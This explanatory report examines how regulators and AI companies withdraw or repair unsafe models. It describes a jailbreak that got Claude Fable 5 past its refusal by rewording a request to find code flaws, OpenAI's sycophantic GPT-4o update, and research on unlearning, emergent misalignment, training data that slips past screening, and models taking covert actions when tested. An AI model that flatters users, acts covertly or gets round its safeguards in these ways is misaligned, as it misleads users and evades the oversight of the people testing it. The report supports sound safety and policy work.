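On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to vacate the order and alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers statutes.

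Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

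Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. According to her account in Fortune (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. The model refused a direct request to look for the flaws but cooperated when they reworded the request as ordinary programming work. The researchers then turned its output into scripts by hand. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Moussouris wrote that this "should never have triggered an export control".

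Anthropic makes the same case with its own tests. It concedes that Fable 5 found a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. But it says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, China already had the capabilities it was denied when foreigners were kept from using Fable 5.

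These tests show that what Amazon got out of the model was ordinary, but not that the jailbreak was harmless. According to Moussouris, the code contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, so it's not very surprising that weaker models could find them. It matters more whether the same rewording would have made Fable 5 find flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and no official has publicly shown that it did.

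Anthropic's description of the result as routine defensive work is a little generous, though. Anthropic itself lists writing exploits among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, so at least one of the reported results was a real failure of the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that officials had heard of jailbreaks by several other companies. The British finding also sounds more serious than Amazon's, but it is unclear whether it influenced the order.

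The government has published much less. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department had reviewed the order and that Kessler said none had to.

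According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

The administration also had a grudge against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but publishing the evidence for the order would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

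### The new classifier

Anthropic says it fixed the problem by retraining a safety classifier, not Fable 5 itself. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, by the company's own count. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This works like a rollback of a single request, because the user still gets an answer, but from an older and less capable model.

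Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware.
- High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits to test a client's network.
- Low-risk uses that mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging.

The classifiers should block the first two groups. But a classifier makes mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic sets it to block many requests from the third group and some from the fourth as well. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had got the model to answer requests within this margin, but no dangerous ones.

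The stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure for the increase. A regulator would need that figure, because a classifier that blocked every request would stop every jailbreak but make the model useless.

As in aviation, the company designed the fix and the government tested it, although it was Anthropic that reported CAISI's verdict. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provided some independent evidence in July, when it tried to break the safeguards of four models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's held, while Grok 4.5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's each failed for under $300. Because FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the fix, the result is weak evidence about the safeguards in June. But it suggests that by late July a regulator should have worried more about other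 companies' models.

The dangerous ability is still in Fable 5's weights, and another jailbreak might unlock it. Both Anthropic and CNAS doubt that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks. A regulator therefore can't sensibly order a developer to eliminate every jailbreak and has to decide which ones are serious enough to require action.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

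1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

A fuller draft that Anthropic published after the model's return adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0.

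Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would presumably get CJS-0 too, since Anthropic says weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The company has effectively made its main defense from June the first criterion. The criterion is convenient for Anthropic but still reasonable. Withdrawing one AI model does little to stop an attacker who can use another, whereas grounding one type of airplane protects its passengers even if other types have the same flaw.

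The drawback is that a jailbreak's level falls as competing models get more capable, even if the jailbreak remains just as dangerous. In 1975, the FAA ordered stronger floors for four types of airliner at once because they shared a danger. An AI regulator could similarly order several developers to fix the same hazard.

CNAS had proposed a similar test four days before Anthropic did. Its version also considers depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task the model does on its own. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other developers' models. The government would then match its response to the risk, from a patch to a cutoff of public access.

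Who assigns the score matters at least as much as the criteria. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported jailbreaks to many developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that they listen but dispute the severity and set their own timelines for fixes.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, extended the idea by proposing a system for rating jailbreaks using capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system resembles CVSS, the standard scale security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

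### How the order compares with an airworthiness directive

Lutnick's letter worked as a safety order, but it lacked most of what the FAA puts in one.

| Element | Airworthiness directive | Commerce Department order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | The FAA describes the unsafe condition in the Federal Register | Lutnick wrote privately and named no specific danger; Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 |
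| Specified action | Operators must inspect, repair, update or stop flying | Anthropic had to get a license before giving foreigners access |
| Deadline | The FAA sets a date or a number of flights, or requires the work before the next flight | The restriction applied at once, with no end date |
| Alternative method | Anyone may propose a different fix that is acceptably safe | Anthropic could apply for a license, but this was not a way to propose a fix |
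| Return criteria | The operator does the required work | The department published none; Sacks said it wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak |

In its 2025 MD-11 directive, the FAA was also vague about the fix, but it at least stated the danger and named the official who could approve a remedy. Anthropic had to work out the terms of Claude Fable 5's return in private talks.

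On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

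In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that Congress should create a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose. He thinks that even if the government's technical case was sound, the government needed a standard way to test Amazon's claim and a remedy in proportion to the danger. He doesn't assume that Anthropic was right or that the order was retaliation.

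Rasser argues that the current system is already open to capture by AI companies and abuse by politicians, the usual objections to such an agency, because officials can act on one company's untested claim about another. This seems right about June, when Amazon's finding led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. Kessler has also told Congress that the bureau still has "tools at our disposal" for companies that don't follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the June executive order.

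But a permanent agency would not be enough. The FAA was decades old when it missed the MD-11's cracked part because it relied on Boeing's assessment. An AI agency would need its own staff who could reproduce a jailbreak and test the fix. Otherwise, it would have to choose between Amazon's account and Anthropic's.

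## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout, without an order from any regulator.

OpenAI replaced the whole model with an earlier version in about a day, whereas Anthropic later fixed Claude Fable 5 by retraining only a classifier. The earlier version of GPT-4o also flattered people, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, thousands of users protested.

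### What the update did

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. OpenAI admitted in the second of its two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

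OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It expected a subtle change, so it didn't announce the update in advance. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How the training signals combined

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

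The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks each change looked good separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one. The primary signal rates the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. User feedback rates them 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on the primary signal, each answer's score is:

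score = *w* × primary rating + (1 − *w*) × user feedback rating

| Weight on the primary signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each lower the weight by 0.1, either one alone takes it from 0.8 to 0.7, and training still favors the honest answer. Both together lower it to 0.6, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights, and real training is much more complicated, but testing each change separately would miss this kind of problem.

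### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered areas such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm done by malicious users, whereas sycophancy mainly harms people who ask for advice in good faith. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no release test for it.

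OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was good, because the trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn much the same kind of approval. A flattering model will probably do well on such a trial even if its advice is bad.

The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model before release. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though the testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the user trial had gone well, and later called this "the wrong call". The update was routine, so OpenAI would have lost little by spending another week finding out what bothered the testers, even though a vague feeling is a weak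 reason to overrule good trial results.

Willison (2025), a software developer, found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second explanation is unusually frank, but nearly everything public about the cause comes from OpenAI, whereas after an air crash the NTSB would check the account of the company involved.

### What the rollback could and could not fix

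Late on Sunday night, OpenAI made an interim fix by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had the previous weights and controlled the service, so it could switch every user back without their cooperation. The update was also only a few days old, so hardly anyone depended on it yet. The Airbus A320 software reversion was quick for similar reasons, though mechanics had to visit each airplane.

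However, the older GPT-4o had a shorter service record than the A320's older software. It was probably the version from late March, which had been in use for about a month, and it wasn't free of the fault. Returning to an earlier version removes only the faults that the update introduced. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published that August, confirms that the company also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, and adds that system prompts have less effect than further training.

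The rollback also couldn't undo the conversations people had already had. In its two post-mortems, OpenAI didn't mention contacting anyone who might have received dangerous advice. A corrective directive could require the company to warn affected users, as carmakers must warn owners.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers within days.

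OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. In an announcement quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, it promised touches like "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The change was delicate because users' approval had helped cause the April problem.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A regulator might prefer this to a full withdrawal, because it restricts a model where the danger is greatest and leaves it available for everything else. But Wu found that some users resented the switching too.

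On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It gave commercial reasons, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage covers all users, it understates the model's popularity, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Even with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.1 percent would be 500,000 people.

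### What a withdrawal costs users

Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o show why people objected to losing GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another called losing a creative partner without notice "a huge blow to business".

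Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2 percent of the posts clear enough to analyze were mainly about finding an alternative. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some people's attempts to find one.

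These studies can't show how most users felt, because both cover only people who joined a campaign. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. Users may also have misjudged what they lost. They called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but the title of a clinical comparison of GPT generations, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), disputes that. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Protest is therefore good evidence that withdrawing a model will hurt people, but not that the model is safe.

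Withdrawing a model also seems to hurt users much less when the order comes early. Almost nobody missed the April update, which OpenAI withdrew after four days, but GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it in August.

How the company withdraws the model also matters. Lai found demands about rights and choice in 52 percent of posts that described the change as forced, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Only 31 posts described the change as forced, so this is suggestive at best. She recommends giving users archives, optional access to the old model or ways to carry parts of the relationship to a new one. A regulator could allow time for this if the danger is moderate. If the model is encouraging suicide, continued access is hard to defend, and the people most attached to it may be most at risk.

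### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. By July 2026 the case was heading for a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

Two legal groups filed seven more suits that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that tracks corporate incidents, the groups allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a later suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his mania.

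The litigation has since widened beyond one model. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits accusing OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

If the claims in the seven suits about GPT-4o's original release are true, the April rollback restored a model that was also dangerous. This will be hard to prove, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that they later harm themselves. But a regulator might not have to prove what caused each death before acting, any more than the FAA did with the MD-11.

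### Whether later models flatter less

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates.

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On its offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users. That is a large improvement, but an outside check would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI designed the tests and used a similar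 score to train GPT-5.

OpenAI has also added tests for related dangers. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, includes two kinds of mental health test. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section headed sycophancy in its chapters on health and alignment. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy test before each release, but the public can't easily tell.

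Independent evidence is less encouraging. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models by having a simulated user put pressure on them over five messages. Depending on the model, they gave in or flattered the user in 26 to 64 percent of 390 scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 27 percent. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all of them came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

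The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so models should be less sycophantic in ordinary conversations. They also didn't test GPT-4o, and outsiders may no longer be able to make the comparison. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its developer service in February 2026, and that the newest snapshot still offered there dates from November 2024. A regulator that wanted to verify a fix would need the company to keep the faulty version available for testing.

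Pulipaka and colleagues also tried simply telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, and its sycophancy rate fell to 3 percent. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the share in which it ignored, distorted or overrode what users had said about themselves rose from 1 to 16 percent. A more careful prompt cut sycophancy to 8 percent without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. A regulator that limited only sycophancy would have preferred the colder model, so it would also need to specify in its order which other behaviors must not get worse.

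## Experiments on whether retraining removes an unsafe behaviour

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o by returning to older weights, and Anthropic fixed Claude Fable 5 by retraining a separate classifier. Neither company had to train a dangerous ability or habit out of a model's existing weights, but a regulator may well want to order that. Researchers have tried it in many experiments, mostly on small models. Retraining can reduce a bad behavior a lot. But the usual methods for deleting knowledge mostly hide it, and a retrained model can pass standard tests and still misbehave in situations the tests don't cover.

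### Why a model has no part to replace

McDonnell Douglas added a support plate to the DC-10's cargo door without changing how the engines ran, but fine-tuning a model to fix one behavior can change others because they share the same weights.

Developers can rarely find the weights that cause a behavior either, so they judge a repair by sampling the model's answers. A sample proves less than it seems to. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is:

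(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model passes all *n* tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have 10,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is often the weakest part of the evidence.

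### Knowledge that comes back after unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose specified knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, while keeping everything else. Developers commonly check whether it worked by asking the model about the topic. But a wrong answer can mean either that the model has lost the fact or that it has learned not to state it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell the difference. They took sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they briefly retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help with another, so the retraining could not teach the missing answers. Any that came back must have been in the weights all along.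 Their measure, using only the held-back facts, was:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every tested method that left the model good at other things, so most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the model.

The result was different for made-up birthdays that the model had only just learned, where two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent. A developer who demonstrates unlearning on freshly taught facts will therefore probably make it look more effective than it is.

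Newer unlearning methods resist some attempts to recover the removed knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) describes one that passed a test in which researchers used prompts to draw out that knowledge. The model's accuracy stayed below that of a model never trained on the material, while an older method, RMU, failed the same test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method designed to survive retraining, but warns that unlearning is not a complete guarantee and recommends independent audits as well.

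The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model that scored 64.4 percent on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning. Researchers later restored the unlearned model's score to 64.7 percent without changing any weights.

The survey also describes a side effect of some methods, which train the model to answer badly whenever words from the forbidden topic appear, even in a harmless question. A model that has unlearned how to modify viruses might give a nurse poor answers about vaccines.

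### Deeper ways to remove knowledge

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that comparing models' answers isn't enough to tell whether a capability has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the first to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A regulator that looked only at the models' answers before the retraining would have concluded that neither knew Korean.

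However, a model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only one relearned Korean about as slowly as the original did. Distillation into a fresh model therefore seems to pass on what the original model does, but not what it has merely suppressed. Lee and colleagues turned this into a three-step method:

1. **Unlearn.** They suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method.
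2. **Add noise.** They damage the model by mixing random numbers into its weights.
3. **Distill.** They train the damaged model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs.

The second step follows a simple formula:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to throw away, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0, the weights stay as they were, and with both at 1, the model starts from scratch. A higher α removes the knowledge more thoroughly but takes more computing to repair the damage.

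At its strongest setting, the method produced models that resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing. The main experiments used models with about 100 million weights and removed simple abilities such as Korean or multiplication, though the method also helped on a test of weapons-related knowledge. For a frontier model, 60 to 80 percent of a full training run would still be very expensive.

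The most thorough option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents about hazardous biology. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

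Filtering has limits too. The models could still use dangerous information given to them in a conversation, so filtering won't help much if a model can search the web. The strictest filter also discarded 8 to 9 percent of all documents, including a lot of harmless science. It is much less clear what a developer should filter out to prevent a habit such as flattery, because a habit isn't a topic.

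Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, came closest to giving a model a replaceable part. Before training, they reserved a small share of the weights for one topic. Examples they labeled as belonging to that topic could change only those weights, which they set to zero after training. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning.

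The method slowed training by 6 percent, which seems reasonable given that it lets a developer remove a dangerous topic later. But the developer has to reserve the weights before training, so a regulator could require the method in future models but couldn't use it to fix one already in service.

### Narrow training with broad side effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. About 20 percent of its answers to eight open-ended questions showed harmful or malicious intent, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

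The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model seemed fine on the same questions. So the change seemed to depend on both the flawed code and whether it looked like a betrayal of the user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. A developer rushing to comply with a corrective directive might train its fix on badly checked examples and create a broader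 problem than the one it set out to solve.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that retraining works. Retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its score to 0.1 percent. Retraining it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the score to 0.5 percent. But some behaviors in a wider set of tests did not fully return to normal, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. These results suggest that retraining should use examples of the task that caused the fault.

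Further evidence comes from an Anthropic project in which AI agents researched ways to train away ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method also made the model safer in a separate audit using longer conversations, and it worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it says the method may have damaged abilities its tests didn't cover. Companies keep updating their models, so a regulator would have to repeat its tests after later updates.

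### Faults that standard tests miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed fixes for emergent misalignment. All three worked on the standard questions, but the misbehavior returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the data that had caused it. How much returned depended on the fix.

- **Mixing in good data.** They trained GPT-4o on insecure code together with ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When the questions resembled programming tasks, the rate was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code.
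- **Training on good data afterwards.** They trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful answers. The rate fell to almost zero on standard questions and to 0.41 percent on the ones that resembled programming tasks.
- **Explaining the bad behavior away.** They added an instruction during training that made the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model would connect the behavior with the instruction and otherwise act normally. This also worked on standard questions, but similar instructions could bring the misbehavior back, including some harmless ones.

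A developer would normally use the second fix on a model already in service, and it did far better than the first. But a failure rate of 0.41 percent still means 4,100 failures in a million conversations, so whether the fix is good enough depends on how bad those answers are.

A regulator should therefore test a repaired model in the circumstances where the fault first appeared, rather than rely on a general safety test. It should also compare the model before and after the fix. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that does this for eight kinds of misbehavior, since a single rate doesn't show how a model is misaligned. It pairs each harmful set of training data with a harmless one to separate the effect of the harmful examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself. It also checks whether the model has become less capable or refuses more often.

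#### Training data that looks safe

Two studies from late 2026 show why a regulator could not avoid these problems just by inspecting the data a company uses for its fix.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data intended to misalign a small research model while passing a screening system similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practice against the system, and with enough attempts it produced data that passed the screening and still misaligned the model, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defenses.

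*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. In their simplest experiment, the researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no words, for a user with a particular name. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the trained copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

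Their explanation is easiest to follow as an equation. Suppose the model learns how strongly to associate German with the task of writing lists (*a*) and with the name (*b*):

German = *a* × task + *b* × name

All the original lists involved both the task and the name, so they establish only that *a* + *b* = 1. Training tends to link the German to the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the task without the name or the German, so training on them pushes *a* to 0. That leaves *b* = 1, and the name alone now brings out German.

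The same thing happened with misbehavior. Training the model only on examples of cheating on a test had little effect on its broader behavior. When clean examples made up 80 percent of the data, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under the instruction that had accompanied the cheating, but did not change under a normal instruction.

Clarke and colleagues used small models, so it isn't clear how often this happens in a large company's training. But an inspector who tested the suspicious examples alone would have found almost nothing wrong with them. The inspector would need to test the model trained on the full mixture, using questions that resemble each part of that mixture.

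### Progress in locating causes

Researchers have begun to link parts of a model's internal activity to particular kinds of misbehavior. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many patterns called features. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they chose the 1,000 that became most active after harmful training. They then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

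The strongest feature was a "toxic persona", which is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. It also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which the standard test found no misaligned answers. A regulator could use such a signal as an early warning, roughly as an inspector looks for small cracks before a part breaks.

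Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models. They returned misaligned models almost to normal by adjusting single features. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead checks whether the harmful answers and the insecure code that caused them would change the model's weights in similar ways.

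Researchers disagree about how general these findings are. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) argues that training leads to general misalignment because it fits the data better and more stably than a narrow fault does. The paper also identifies an internal pattern for general misalignment that developers could monitor. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern that carried over from one misaligned model to another. In its experiments, the best predictor of misbehaviour was how closely a question resembled the harmful training data.

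If they are right, a detector built for one model may not work on the next, and the regulator would need a new one for each. Their result also supports testing close to the original fault. Wang and colleagues had an easy problem because they already knew what the misbehavior looked like and had the model from before the harmful training. A regulator investigating an unexplained incident might have neither of these advantages.

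### When a model recognizes the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with real users. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

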